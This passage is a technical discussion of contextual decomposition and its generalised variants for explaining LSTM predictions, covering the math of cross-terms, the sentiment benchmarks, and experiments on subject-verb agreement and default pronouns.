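The input gate and the candidate update each have four shares of the same kinds, and their product has sixteen cross-terms. Eight of them are focal:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta_t^u ={}& (i^x + i^\beta) \odot (g^x + g^\beta + g^b)\\
&+ i^b \odot (g^x + g^\beta),
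\end{aligned}
$$

and $\gamma_t^u = i_t \odot g_t - \beta_t^u$ collects the rest. The new cell state then has the parts $\beta_t^c = \beta_t^f + \beta_t^u$ and $\gamma_t^c = \gamma_t^f + \gamma_t^u$. The nine-term example follows the same rule, with the current word and $\beta_{t-1}$ merged into one focal part. Jumelet and colleagues merge them in this way, and so count fifteen cross-terms for the two products together, of which CD keeps five in β.

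At a step outside the phrase, the current word is part of the context. Every term with a share of the current word moves to γ, which leaves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta_t^f &= (f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta_{t-1}^c,\\
\beta_t^u &= i^\beta \odot (g^\beta + g^b) + i^b \odot g^\beta .
\end{aligned}
$$

(The general formula in the 2018 appendix has a misprint here. Its condition for moving $x_t$ into $\gamma_t^f$ reads $t > q,\ t < r$, but β and γ add up to the cell state only if the condition is that $t$ lies outside the phrase.)

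Every term in these two lines contains an earlier β or a share that comes from one, so β is exactly zero before the phrase begins. If the product of two intercepts counted as focal at every step, β would start accumulating at the first word of the text, and even an empty phrase would get a score.

### What later words do to the phrase's share

After the phrase ends, the forget gates at later words scale its contribution, and CD divides each of these gates too. Suppose the phrase has left 0.38 in the cell, and the next word lowers the forget gate to 0.2. The intercept's share of the gate is 0.7, the context's share is −0.5, and the phrase's own share is negligible. The network keeps $0.2 \times 0.38 = 0.076$ of what the phrase left, while CD keeps $0.7 \times 0.38 = 0.266$ in β and puts −0.190 in γ. CD therefore preserves most of the phrase's score even though the LSTM has erased most of its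 contribution, and it counts the erasure as a negative contribution from the context. This is one way "my favorite" can keep a positive score inside "used to be my favorite".

The same rule also lowers the phrase's score when later words hold the forget gate open. Suppose the gate is 0.95 at every step, with 0.7 coming from the intercept and 0.25 from the context. After ten more words, the cell still holds 60% of the phrase's original contribution. If the phrase adds nothing further through the hidden state, β holds only 3% of that original contribution, and γ holds the rest of what remains because the context helped preserve it. A phrase near the start of a long text can therefore get a small score even though the network retains much of its contribution. Generalised contextual decomposition, which Jumelet and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the analyst count such terms as focal.

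### The hidden state and the final score

The hidden state needs one more factorisation, of the tanh of the cell state, and one more gate:

$$
\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta_t^c), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma_t^c).
$$

Murdoch and colleagues do not expand the output gate $o_t$. They note that it could be split like the forget gate, but report that doing so did not improve their results. Jumelet and colleagues do split it, and include in β only the shares of the phrase and the intercept.

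Leaving the output gate undecomposed lets the context affect β directly. Suppose the cell was empty before the nine-term example, so that it now holds a focal part of 0.38 and a remainder of −0.06. The factorised tanh turns these into 0.366 and −0.057. With an output gate of 0.9, the focal part of the hidden state is 0.329. If different surrounding words lowered the gate to 0.1 and changed nothing else, the focal part would be 0.037. The 2018 definition of β as the contribution made "solely" by the phrase is therefore too strong. The context also affects β through the factorised shares.

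After the last word, the classifier's weight matrix $W$ multiplies both parts, $\beta_T$ and $\gamma_T$. The vector $W\beta_T$ has one score per class, and in every pass $W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$ equals the model's output before the softmax. For two classes, Murdoch and colleagues report the difference between the two scores. They found that this difference was essentially the same as either score alone, up to a factor of two.

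In *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) describe CD as a way to approximate Shapley values in polynomial time. This is accurate for the activations, where CD averages over orders, but less accurate for the products. A two-player Shapley value would give the phrase half of its interaction with the context, but CD gives it none.

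### Why the terms need regrouping

CD combines all the cross-terms back into two vectors after every word. Zhang and Nie's symbolic expansion keeps them separate and has 3,211 terms after three words, even without the intercepts.

That figure follows from the LSTM's equations. After the first word, the cell state and the hidden state have one term each. At the second word, every gate has two parts, one from the word and one from $h_1$. The forget gate times the old cell state gives $2 \times 1$ terms and the input gate times the candidate gives $2 \times 2$, so the cell state has 6 terms. The two parts of the output gate double this to 12 in the hidden state. At the third word, every gate has 13 parts, one from the word and 12 from $h_2$. The cell state then has $13 \times 6 + 13 \times 13 = 247$ terms, and the hidden state has $13 \times 247 = 3{,}211$. A fourth word would give the hidden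 state about 36 billion terms. Each count soon comes close to the cube of the one before, so the growth is faster than exponential, which is how Zhang and Nie describe it. CD handles 24 cross-terms per unit at every step, however long the text is.

Most of the 3,211 terms arise because the network reuses its earlier states. Of these, 2,574 combine only the first two words, 581 combine all three, 28 combine the first and third, and 9 combine the second and third. Zhang and Nie suggest that this mixing may help to explain why LSTMs represent sequences so well. The count is weak evidence for this, since it depends only on the architecture and would be the same for a network with random weights.

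Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that regrouping requires a separate pass for each phrase, so the computation needed to score every word grows with the square of the text's length.

### Interaction scores by subtraction

Two phrases that CD scores separately each lose the terms they have in common. An analyst can recover these by scoring the two together and subtracting:

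$$
\text{interaction}(A, B) = \text{CD}(A \cup B) - \text{CD}(A) - \text{CD}(B).
$$

In the nine-term example, let $A$ be the focal input, which has a score of 0.38, and let $B$ be the context. When $B$ is the phrase, its score is $-0.02 + 0.01 - 0.08 = -0.09$. When $A$ and $B$ together are the phrase, γ contains only the product of the intercepts, and the score is $0.32 - 0.04 = 0.28$. The interaction is $0.28 - 0.38 + 0.09 = -0.01$, which is the sum of the two mixed terms, −0.06 and 0.05. A small interaction score may therefore result from larger effects of opposite sign that almost cancel.

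The subtraction leaves only the mixed terms here because $A$ and $B$ make up the whole input. With the intercept first, its share is the same in all three passes, and the shares of $A$ and $B$ add up to the share of the two combined. In a longer text with other words, merging $A$ and $B$ into one summand changes the factorised shares, and the interaction score includes some of that change as well as the mixed terms.

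CD's word scores come from separate passes and generally don't add up to the model's full output, although the β and γ of any single pass do. In this example the two scores sum to 0.29, while the product is 0.32. This corrects a detail in the comparison of methods by Arras and colleagues, who list the full output as the total that CD's word scores redistribute.

### The sentiment experiments of 2018

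Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on two collections of reviews labeled positive or negative. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) consists of film reviews of 2 to 52 words, with human sentiment labels for each whole review and for every phrase in its parse tree. The Yelp collection has 560,000 training reviews and 38,000 test reviews, averaging 160 words. The LSTM classified 87.2% of SST reviews and 95.4% of Yelp reviews correctly. To save computing time, they explained only a random sample of Yelp reviews with at most 40 words.

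CD was compared with leave-one-out, gradient times input, integrated gradients (which accumulates gradients along a path from a reference to the input), and Murdoch and Szlam's word scores, called "cell decomposition". Only CD and leave-one-out score a phrase as a unit. For the other methods, the word scores were summed to score a phrase.

To test each method on single words, Murdoch and colleagues correlated its scores for the words in the validation set with the coefficients of a logistic regression. They argue that the coefficients are a sensible measure of a word's importance if the regression is accurate. On SST, the regression reached 83.2% accuracy, four points below the LSTM.

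For longer phrases, they searched SST for reviews in which a phrase covering one to two thirds of the text has the opposite label to the whole review. One example begins with praise for the actress Robin Tunney and ends with a complaint about her choice of roles. In their view, a good method should still score the positive phrases above the negative ones. They measured the separation with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. A value of 0.74 means that, at some cut-off score, the percentage of negative phrases below it is 74 points higher than the percentage of positive phrases.

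| Method | Word correlation, SST | Word correlation, Yelp | Phrase separation (KS), SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

CD only narrowly beats integrated gradients in the first column, and it loses to cell decomposition on Yelp. The phrase test favours CD more. Integrated gradients gave a negative total to 87% of the positive phrases, and cell decomposition ranked the two groups the wrong way round, so it scored zero. Among the baselines, the gradient is worst on words in both collections but best on phrases, so the two tests clearly measure different things. CD is the only method that does well on both tests.

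A similar search on Yelp looked for phrases of at most five words that contain a part with the opposite sentiment, as "used to be my favorite" contains "favorite". The sentiment labels came from a logistic regression on word sequences, and a phrase qualified if its score had an absolute value above 1.5. CD clearly separated the score distributions of positive and negative parts, which were nearly the same under all the older methods.

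Only the negation experiment depends on the expansion of products. Murdoch and colleagues took phrases of fewer than ten words from SST's training set in which a word such as "not", "lacks" or "never" comes near the start and a positive or negative phrase follows. To measure the interaction, they subtracted the CD scores of the negation word and the phrase it negates from the CD score of the whole phrase. The interactions were positive for phrases like "isn't a bad film" and negative for phrases like "isn't very interesting". Both kinds lay at the outer edges of the distribution for all short phrases, so the LSTM treats negation as an unusually strong interaction. Leave-one-out was the only other method compared that could produce interaction scores, and its scores for the two groups overlapped around zero. Murdoch and colleagues present these results as histograms and don't report an error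 rate.

Since $\beta_T$ is a vector, it can also represent a phrase. The phrases with vectors closest to that of "not bad" were "never dull" and "n't drag", and for "not entertaining" they were "not funny" and "not engaging". These neighbours are plausible, though the published table shows only a selection.

### Benchmarks that ignore context

Arras and colleagues reject the comparison with logistic regression because a bag-of-words model ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. Agreement with such a model is therefore not evidence that an explanation of the LSTM is correct. They extend the objection to the phrase tests, because a human label for a phrase also ignores the rest of the sentence. An explanation that correctly assigns a negative effect to "favorite" after "used to be" would score lower on all these tests.

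The benchmark is easier to defend if one accepts that CD aims to measure something independent of context, such as what the network has learned about "favorite" in general. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives this position a formal basis. What two phrases gain by being together is their joint score minus their separate scores, which is meaningful only if the separate scores don't already contain the effect of one phrase on the other. On this view, a phrase should keep its score when the words around it change.

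This defence is a problem for CD because its β changes with the surrounding words, as Jin and colleagues point out. Running the network on the phrase alone is also a much simpler way to get a score without context. Jin and colleagues included this method, under the name Direct Feed, when they repeated the correlation tests on their own LSTMs. They also added TACRED, a data set for identifying how two entities in a sentence are related.

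| Method | SST, words | SST, phrases | Yelp, words | TACRED, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Feed | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Sampling and contextual decomposition | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The phrase column gives the correlation with SST's human labels, and the word columns give the correlation with a linear model's coefficients. Direct Feed beats CD on all three sentiment measures, although it doesn't use the review it is supposed to explain. This strongly supports Arras and colleagues. The correlations can show that an LSTM has learned the usual sentiment of words, but not that CD has correctly traced a particular prediction.

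The last row is the variant that Jin and colleagues propose. It replaces the division of each activation with an average over sampled contexts. A language model generates 20 alternatives for the ten words next to the phrase, and the focal share is the average change in the activation when the phrase's part is removed. This makes the scores less dependent on context. The variant improves on CD in every column, but on the sentiment data it performs about as well as Direct Feed.

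CD's β and γ add up to the score the model gave the review, whereas Direct Feed scores a phrase on its own, and that score is not part of the review's score. The 2018 tests do not measure this advantage of CD. Testing for it requires tasks with known answers or edits to the text itself, and CD's results on the arithmetic and deletion tests of Arras and colleagues were mixed.

The objection applies less to the negation experiment than to the others. That experiment tests whether the network's own interaction has the right sign, and a bag-of-words model has no interactions to imitate. However, Direct Feed could produce the same kind of interaction score by subtraction, and the 2018 comparison did not include it.

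### Building a tree of phrases

CD requires the analyst to choose a phrase in advance, and a 20-word sentence contains 210 unbroken sequences of words. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, automated the choice with agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). ACD computes the CD score of each word and places the words in a queue, highest score first. It removes the top group from the queue, together with any others that score nearly as high, and adds them to a tree. It then extends each of these groups by one neighbouring word to form longer candidates, which it adds to the queue. ACD repeats these steps until the tree includes every word.

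A candidate's priority is its CD score minus the score of the group it grew from. Singh and colleagues call this difference the interaction, but it also contains the added word's own effect. In the nine-term example, adding the context to the focal input changes the score from 0.38 to 0.28. The context's own score accounts for −0.09 of this −0.10 change, and the remaining −0.01 is interaction. A strongly positive neighbour can therefore join a group early even if the network only adds the two effects.

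The trees can show where a prediction went wrong. In one SST review that the LSTM misclassified as positive, ACD correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a long phrase saying the cast could not lift the film out of the ordinary as negative. The error appeared only where the two phrases joined, which suggests that the network had learned a positive interaction it should not have.

Singh and colleagues also tested the trees on eleven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The students saw explanations from two models, one of which was a copy of the other with some weights shuffled to make it less accurate, and had to pick the more accurate model. On SST, they did better than chance only with ACD and plain CD, and the difference between those two was not significant, so for text this task gives no clear evidence that the tree adds anything to the CD scores.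 The students ranked ACD first for making them trust the model, but a convincing explanation can raise trust whether or not it is accurate.

ACD changed CD's rules to handle image networks, where the original rules had worked badly. The new rules compute the focal part of an activation from β alone and divide each intercept between β and γ according to their size. They seem to suit LSTMs poorly. In tests by Jin and colleagues, ACD with these rules had a word correlation of 0.25 on SST, compared with 0.62 for the original CD.

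Zhang and Nie asked whether such trees amount to a grammar. They trained LSTMs with 50 and 500 hidden units on SST and ran a simplified ACD that always selects the remaining word with the largest score in either direction. Because its running time grows with the cube of the sentence length, they used only sentences shorter than 20 words. They measured how many groupings each tree shares with the output of a standard syntactic parser, and with trees that always branch left or right. The figures are Jaccard similarities, the percentage of all groupings in either tree that appear in both.

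| Trees | Parser | Left-branching | Right-branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.6 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| LSTM, 50 units | 29.7 | 36.9 | 25.7 |
| LSTM, 500 units | 30.2 | 33.7 | 32.5 |

The trees from the LSTMs are only two or three points closer to the parser's than random trees are. Those from the smaller network look more like plain left-branching trees than syntactic ones. One explanation is that the algorithm begins with the words that carry the most sentiment, and a sentiment task doesn't require those words to form grammatical units. Zhang and Nie give a similar explanation and suggest repeating the experiment on a model trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

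They also trained new networks that read a sentence along the branches of a tree. With the parser's trees, the better of two designs classified 78.1% of whole sentences correctly. With the trees from the LSTMs, its accuracy was 63.3% and 58.0%, although the LSTMs themselves had reached 82.2% and 85.3%. Zhang and Nie conclude that the trees are not equivalent to the LSTM's own computation. The experiment may exaggerate the gap, because the phrases in the generated trees were labeled with CD scores for training, while SST supplies human labels for the phrases in its parse trees. Poor labels could have lowered the accuracy even if the trees had the right shape.

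## Choosing which interactions belong to the focal input

CD never credits the focal phrase with its interactions with the context. In 2019, Jumelet and colleagues introduced generalised contextual decomposition (GCD), which factorises the gates and multiplies out the products as CD does, but lets the analyst choose which cross-terms enter β. They used it to measure how much of a language model's prediction comes from the subject of a sentence and how much from intercepts that are the same for every sentence.

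### Three sets of cross-terms

CD keeps in β five of the fifteen cross-terms that GCD counts at each step. GCD's standard set, IN, adds three more to these five. Two of these combine a signal from the phrase with a gate share from the context, one for the old cell state and one for the candidate update. The third is the product of the two intercept shares, which counts as focal only while the network is processing the phrase.

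If $i^\beta$ and $g^\beta$ are the phrase's shares of the input gate and the candidate, with the current word included where it belongs to the phrase, IN comes to

$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta_t^f &= f_t \odot \beta_{t-1}^c,\\
\beta_t^u &= i_t \odot g^\beta + i^\beta \odot g^b + [t \in \text{phrase}]\; i^b \odot g^b .
\end{aligned}
$$

The bracket is 1 inside the phrase and 0 outside it. The whole gate multiplies the phrase's signal, whereas CD uses only the shares of the gate that come from the phrase and the intercept.

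A second set, no-INTERCEPT, leaves out every term that contains an intercept share and keeps four of the fifteen. In the nine-term example from the account of CD, the sets give the following focal scores.

| Gate part × candidate part | Value | CD | IN | no-INTERCEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal × focal | 0.15 | yes | yes | yes |
| Focal × intercept | 0.03 | yes | yes | no |
| Intercept × focal | 0.20 | yes | yes | no |
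| Context × focal | 0.05 | no | yes | yes |
| Intercept × intercept | 0.04 | no | yes | no |
| Focal score | | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

All three sets leave the other four terms in γ.

The third set, INTERCEPT*, has no focal phrase, so every word belongs to the context. β starts with the network's initial states and collects the products of intercepts at each step. In the example, about 0.04 would enter β if the previous state were empty. At later steps, the whole forget gate scales this amount, so the words of the sentence still affect how much of it remains. Jumelet and colleagues obtain the initial states by running the network on a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, which gave better results than zeros. INTERCEPT* therefore measures what the network would carry forward with the sentence's gates but none of its content.

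The treatment of the intercept product is open to question. CD always puts it in γ. Jumelet and colleagues credit the amendment to Singh and colleagues, whose paper gives a rule for dividing intercepts in convolutional and fully connected layers, but not in LSTM gates. Under the amendment, a word with no influence on any gate or candidate would still get a score (0.04 in the example), which violates the null-player property. A word's IN score therefore includes some of the network's default behaviour, which matters for the experiments below.

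### A signal from the phrase and a gate from the context

Of the two mixed terms in the example, IN includes the focal signal gated by the context (0.05) and leaves out the context's signal gated by the focal input (−0.06). Number agreement motivates this choice. In "The boys near the car greet", the subject "boys" determines that the verb is "greet" and not "greets", but the words in between determine when the network needs this information. If the context opens a gate at the right moment, CD moves the subject's information to γ, so the subject seems to contribute little to a verb whose form depends on it alone. Jumelet and colleagues took the idea from the 2017 backward rule of Arras and colleagues, which gives all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate (signal-take-all).

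The change removes both distortions that later forget gates cause in CD. In the earlier example of a nearly closed gate, IN keeps 0.076 in β, as the network does, while CD keeps 0.266. In the example of a gate that stays open for ten words, IN keeps 60% of the phrase's original contribution in β, compared with 3% in CD. But tracking memory more accurately makes the score depend more on the surrounding words. If "used to be" partly closes the input gate to "favorite", IN subtracts the reduction from the score for "favorite", while CD subtracts it from the context's score. An analyst who wants to know what the network has learned about "favorite" in general therefore has a reason to stay with CD.

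The paper writes out the additions only for the cell state. Its output gate formula, given for CD, has no context share. The timing argument also applies to the output gate, because it controls how much of the cell's content reaches the verb prediction.

The reason also assumes that the focal word supplies content and the other words supply timing. This fits a subject and its verb, but it fits "not" poorly, because much of the effect of "not" may be to change how much of "good" enters the cell. That effect is the product of a focal gate share and a context signal, which IN leaves in γ. Even grammatical number isn't carried only by signals. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) trained simple classifiers on the internal values of an LSTM and found that a subject's number was associated with several of the LSTM's gates.

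Jin and colleagues avoid the asymmetry by treating a product in the same way as an activation. Their focal share is

$$
\beta' = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\beta_1+\gamma_1)\odot(\beta_2+\gamma_2) - \gamma_1\odot\gamma_2\bigr],
$$

where the average is over sampled contexts. It contains both mixed terms. For the single context of the running example, with the intercepts included in γ, the focal share is $0.32 - 0.5 \times (-0.1) = 0.37$. This is the occlusion score of the product, and CD's 0.38 is the effect of the focal input alone when the intercepts are always present. A two-player Shapley value would lie halfway, at 0.375. Without the intercept product, IN gives 0.43, which is outside the range of the other three. This can happen whenever the two mixed terms have opposite signs, because IN then takes one and leaves the one that would offset it.

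In return, the scores add up. When the context is the focal input, its IN score without the intercept product is $-0.02 + 0.01 - 0.08 - 0.06 = -0.15$. Adding 0.43 for the original focal input and 0.04 for the product of the two intercepts gives 0.32, the whole product. Each mixed term is counted exactly once because it goes to the input that supplies the signal. In a longer text the sum is only approximate, because merging different groups of words changes the factorised shares.

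### What predicts the verb

Jumelet and colleagues applied the three sets to a language model that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia text. A language model scores every word in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. The model's final layer, the decoder, computes these scores from the hidden state and has a separate intercept for each word. The agreement test compares the scores of the two forms of a verb after the same sentence opening. The prediction is correct if the form that matches the subject scores higher.

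The sentences come from a collection by Lakretz and colleagues (2019) and follow fixed templates. In the simple template, the verb comes directly after the subject, as in "The boy greets". The nounPP template puts a phrase with a second noun between them, as in "The boys near the car greet", and the namePP template uses a person's name in place of that noun. A noun in this position that differs in number from the subject is called an attractor, because the verb can wrongly agree with it.

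The first experiment measured each word's share of the verb's score, which is the focal score divided by the total. A plural subject had the largest share of a plural verb's score. A singular subject had a surprisingly small share of a singular verb's score, much of which came from other words. These shares are hard to interpret because adding the same constant to the score of every word in the vocabulary changes the shares without changing the language model's predictions.

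The second experiment doesn't have this problem, because it compares scores directly. Jumelet and colleagues discarded the contributions of interactions outside the chosen set and checked which verb form had the higher remaining score. They call this pruning, but the unchanged network processes the whole sentence with its gates at their usual values, and the analyst then drops part of the final sum. For IN and no-INTERCEPT, the focal input was the subject. The table shows the percentage of correct verb forms. The figures in brackets leave out the decoder's intercept.

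| Template | Subject, second noun | Full model | IN | INTERCEPT* | no-INTERCEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | singular | 100 | 73.3 (91.3) | 97.3 (100) | 69.7 (86.3) |
| Simple | plural | 100 | 100 (100) | 32.7 (7.7) | 100 (100) |
| nounPP | singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 (99.7) | 99.8 (99.8) | 72.7 (88.7) |
| nounPP | singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 (99.3) | 98.8 (99.8) | 60.5 (83.5) |
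| nounPP | plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 (100) | 0.0 (0.0) | 100 (100) |
| nounPP | plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 (99.3) | 7.0 (0.5) | 99.8 (100) |
| namePP | singular, name | 99.3 | 97.7 (91.3) | 99.4 (100) | 76.2 (90.9) |
| namePP | plural, name | 68.9 | 98.3 (98.2) | 1.3 (0.0) | 99.9 (99.9) |

The contrast is sharpest for a plural subject with a singular attractor. The full model is correct 92.0% of the time, the subject's contribution alone is always correct, and the intercepts' contribution is never correct. INTERCEPT* selects the singular verb almost regardless of the subject, which explains its near-perfect accuracy for singular subjects. When the intercept terms are removed, accuracy stays at 99.8% or more for plural subjects but falls to between 60.5% and 76.2% for singular ones.

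From this, Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model uses default reasoning, in which the singular is a default encoded in the weights and the model predicts a plural verb only when it has enough explicit evidence. The default doesn't simply follow frequency, since the plural verbs in the test occurred more than five times as often in the training text as the singular ones. The decoder's intercepts are also higher on average for plural verbs, whereas the gates' intercepts favor the singular. A second language model, by Józefowicz and colleagues (2016), gave similar results.

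The full model's errors fit this account fairly well. If the singular is the default, a plural noun is positive evidence and so should cause more errors than a singular one. A plural attractor lowers accuracy by 12 points after a singular subject, while a singular attractor lowers it by 7 points after a plural subject. With a name between subject and verb, accuracy drops little when the subject is singular but is only 68.9% when it is plural.

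A singular subject provides evidence for a singular verb. This evidence is weaker than what a plural subject provides for a plural verb, and the decoder's bias toward plurals hides part of it. When the decoder's intercept is left out, the contribution of a singular subject gives the right verb in 91.3% to 99.7% of cases. When the gates' intercept terms are also left out, it is still right in 83.5% to 90.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures in brackets therefore don't fit the stronger claim that the model's singular predictions cannot be clearly traced to its input.

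### "He" as the default pronoun

The pronoun experiment used sentence beginnings such as "The father likes the woman, because", after which the model can continue with "he" or "she". Jumelet and colleagues built 500 sentences for each combination of male and female subject and object, using templates from WinoBias, a collection for testing gender bias. One version has nouns with a definite gender, such as "king" and "bride". The other has occupations that are only stereotypically male or female, such as "doctor" and "nurse". Either pronoun can be correct when the two people differ in gender, so the test records how often "he" scores higher than "she". For definite nouns the percentages are:

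| Subject, object | Full model | Subject alone | Object alone | INTERCEPT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| male, male | 100 | 100 (93.2) | 100 (97.8) | 100 (93.2) |
| male, female | 58.6 | 100 (86.4) | 47.2 (0.8) | 100 (96.0) |
| female, male | 37.0 | 29.2 (0.6) | 100 (97.2) | 100 (98.0) |
| female, female | 1.2 | 77.2 (0.8) | 88.8 (1.2) | 100 (92.2) |

The result depends heavily on the decoder's intercept, which is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". In sentences about two women, the subject's contribution favours "he" 77.2% of the time when the intercept is included, but favours "she" more than 99% of the time when it is left out. Female nouns thus provide clear evidence for "she", but that evidence alone often isn't enough to overcome the intercept's 1.66 advantage for "he".

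Male nouns favour "he" even without the decoder's intercept. But their IN scores include terms with the gates' intercepts, which themselves favour "he" in over 92% of sentences. The pronoun results lack a no-INTERCEPT column, so they don't show how much of this preference comes from the nouns.

In sentences with stereotyped occupations, the full model's scores strongly favoured "he", even without any decomposition. When both occupations were stereotypically female, the model scored "he" higher than "she" in 84.6% of the sentences. With the decoder's intercept left out, the subject's contribution alone favoured "he" in 75.6% of them. "He" was also nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the training text, so the default here is the more common form, unlike with verbs.

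A heat map in the same paper compares each word's share of the score for "he" with its share of the score for "she", and dividing by the total can again mislead. If a word adds 2 to both scores, and the totals are 10 for "he" and 8 for "she", its shares are 0.20 and 0.25. The word then appears to favour "she", although it has no effect on the choice between them.

### Moving the intercept

Jumelet and colleagues obtained the results above by averaging over all orders of the terms when factorising a gate. They had first used the convention of Murdoch and colleagues, which keeps the intercept first, and noticed its effect only after peer review. They then changed the main results and put both versions in an appendix, so readers can check how much the conclusions depend on the convention.

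On simple singular sentences, INTERCEPT* falls only slightly, from 100% with the intercept first to 97.3% with all orders. No-INTERCEPT rises from 7.7% to 69.7%, and IN falls from 100% to 73.3%. The model, the sentences and the chosen cross-terms are the same, so these changes come entirely from how the method divides each activation.

The convention's true effect on no-INTERCEPT may be even larger, because the intercept-first figures may leave out the decoder's intercept. It is unclear from the appendix whether they do, but in all eight rows their INTERCEPT* column is within 0.4 points of the all-orders figures that leave it out. If the intercept-first figures do leave it out, the proper comparison for no-INTERCEPT on simple singular sentences is 7.7% with 86.3%.

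Jumelet and colleagues say that the pattern is unaltered, because no-INTERCEPT is less accurate for singular subjects than for plural ones under both conventions. That is true, but the low accuracies have different causes. This is clearer if one converts them into the percentage of sentences in which the no-INTERCEPT score selects the plural verb:

| Template | Subject, second noun | Intercept first | All orders |
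|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | singular | 92.3 | 30.3 |
| Simple | plural | 65.7 | 100 |
| nounPP | singular, singular | 85.2 | 27.3 |
| nounPP | singular, plural | 85.7 | 39.5 |
| nounPP | plural, singular | 82.7 | 100 |
| nounPP | plural, plural | 81.0 | 99.8 |
| namePP | singular, name | 87.6 | 23.8 |
| namePP | plural, name | 82.0 | 99.9 |

When the intercept comes first, the score selects the plural about equally often after singular and plural subjects, and in simple sentences it does so more often after singular ones. The score contains almost no usable information about the subject's number, so it can't show that singular subjects depend more on the intercepts than plural subjects do. When all orders are used, the choice between singular and plural depends strongly on the subject.

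A likely reason is that an intercept placed first is credited with the gate's resting value, which can be most of the gate's total value. Removing the intercept terms then removes most of the signal at every gate, so little of the subject's contribution reaches the output. In that case, the 7.7% would be a result of the factorisation, not a fact about singular nouns.

The pronoun results also depend on the convention. For sentences about two women, the subject's contribution favours "he" in 50.0% of cases when the intercept comes first and in 77.2% when all orders are used. INTERCEPT* favours "he" in every sentence under both conventions.

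Under both conventions, the intercepts favour singular verbs and "he" by default, and a plural subject on its own is enough for a plural verb, with an accuracy of at least 98%. How much a singular prediction depends on the intercepts is much less certain, because that figure changes with the choice of factorisation, and nothing in the network determines that choice.

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, studied agreement without factorising any gates. They replaced the subject's word vector with the midpoint between its singular and plural forms, which they treat as the noun without number. They then moved gradually from this midpoint to the real noun and added up the gradients of the difference in score between the correct and incorrect verb forms. The chain rule splits this total exactly into contributions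 from separate paths through the gates and states.

Most of the influence of a subject's number travelled along one path, whatever the surrounding words were. Attractors sent an opposing influence along an equivalent path of their own, without weakening the subject's path, and errors occurred when this influence was strong enough to outweigh the subject's. The subject's number supported the correct verb for both singular and plural subjects, which is further evidence against the view that singular predictions don't use the subject.

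Such a result is compatible with a singular default, because the method measures changes from the midpoint. Suppose the singular verb leads by 1 at the midpoint, leads by 4 with "boy" and trails by 2 with "boys". Each noun then shifts the lead by 3, in opposite directions, even though the model favours the singular when number is absent. The lead at the midpoint would be a fairly direct measure of the default and requires no decision about cross-terms, although the model wasn't trained on inputs halfway between two word vectors.

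Kersten and colleagues extended GCD to a recurrent network with attention. In some of their English and Dutch models, a plural subject got more credit for a singular verb than a singular subject did. This complicates the plural half of the account, since we would expect the opposite if plural nouns reliably supplied evidence for plural verbs.

### Interaction as a measure of dependence

GCD has to give each interaction to one side or the other. Saphra and Lopez leave the interaction undivided and use its size to measure how much two groups of words depend on each other. They take CD's focal part of the hidden state for group $A$, for group $B$ and for both together, and define their decompositional interdependence (DI) as

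$$
DI^t(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h^t_{A\cup B} - (h^t_A + h^t_B)\rVert_2}{\lVert h^t_{A\cup B}\rVert_2}.
$$

The numerator of DI is the interaction that CD obtains by subtraction, here for the whole vector and without its sign. The denominator adjusts for the size of the joint contribution. DI is computed at the first step at which the network has read both groups, to limit the loss of information over time. A value of 0 means the two contributions add. In the nine-term example, where the interaction is −0.01 and the joint score is 0.28, DI is $0.01/0.28 \approx 0.04$.

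Saphra and Lopez expected high DI values for idioms such as "piece of cake", but left testing this to later research. In their English experiment, they tested whether DI follows syntax. They trained a one-layer LSTM with 400 units on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and computed DI for pairs of words in a syntactically annotated corpus. The distance between two words is the number of links between them in the sentence's dependency tree. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the".

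Words that are close in the sentence have a higher DI, and Singhvi and colleagues later found the same pattern for interactions in GPT-2 and BERT. Since words that are close in the syntax tree also tend to be close in the sentence, Saphra and Lopez compared only pairs with the same number of words between them. They also separated open word classes, such as nouns and adjectives, from closed ones, such as determiners and prepositions, because closed classes are easier to predict. Within these groups, DI broadly decreased as syntactic distance increased, most clearly for words that were further apart in the sentence. The LSTM was not given the trees in training, so this suggests that it learned to combine words roughly according to their grammatical structure.

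They then asked how a network learns to combine words in this way. They hypothesized that an LSTM learns short sequences first and builds longer dependencies on top of them. To test this, they generated a corpus of a million symbols, mostly chosen at random from a vocabulary of 1,000. They inserted a rule 1,000 times, each time as an opening symbol, a stretch of other symbols they call the scaffold, and a closing symbol. The rule imitates "either ... or", where the scaffold would be a clause such as "Socrates is mortal".

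In one version of the corpus, the scaffolds were random and appeared nowhere else. In the other, they came from a list of 100 phrases, each of which also occurred 1,000 times outside the rule, often enough for the network to memorise it. A network trained on these familiar scaffolds learned faster to predict the closing symbol when tested on the same phrases, but it never learned to predict it well when tested on new random scaffolds.

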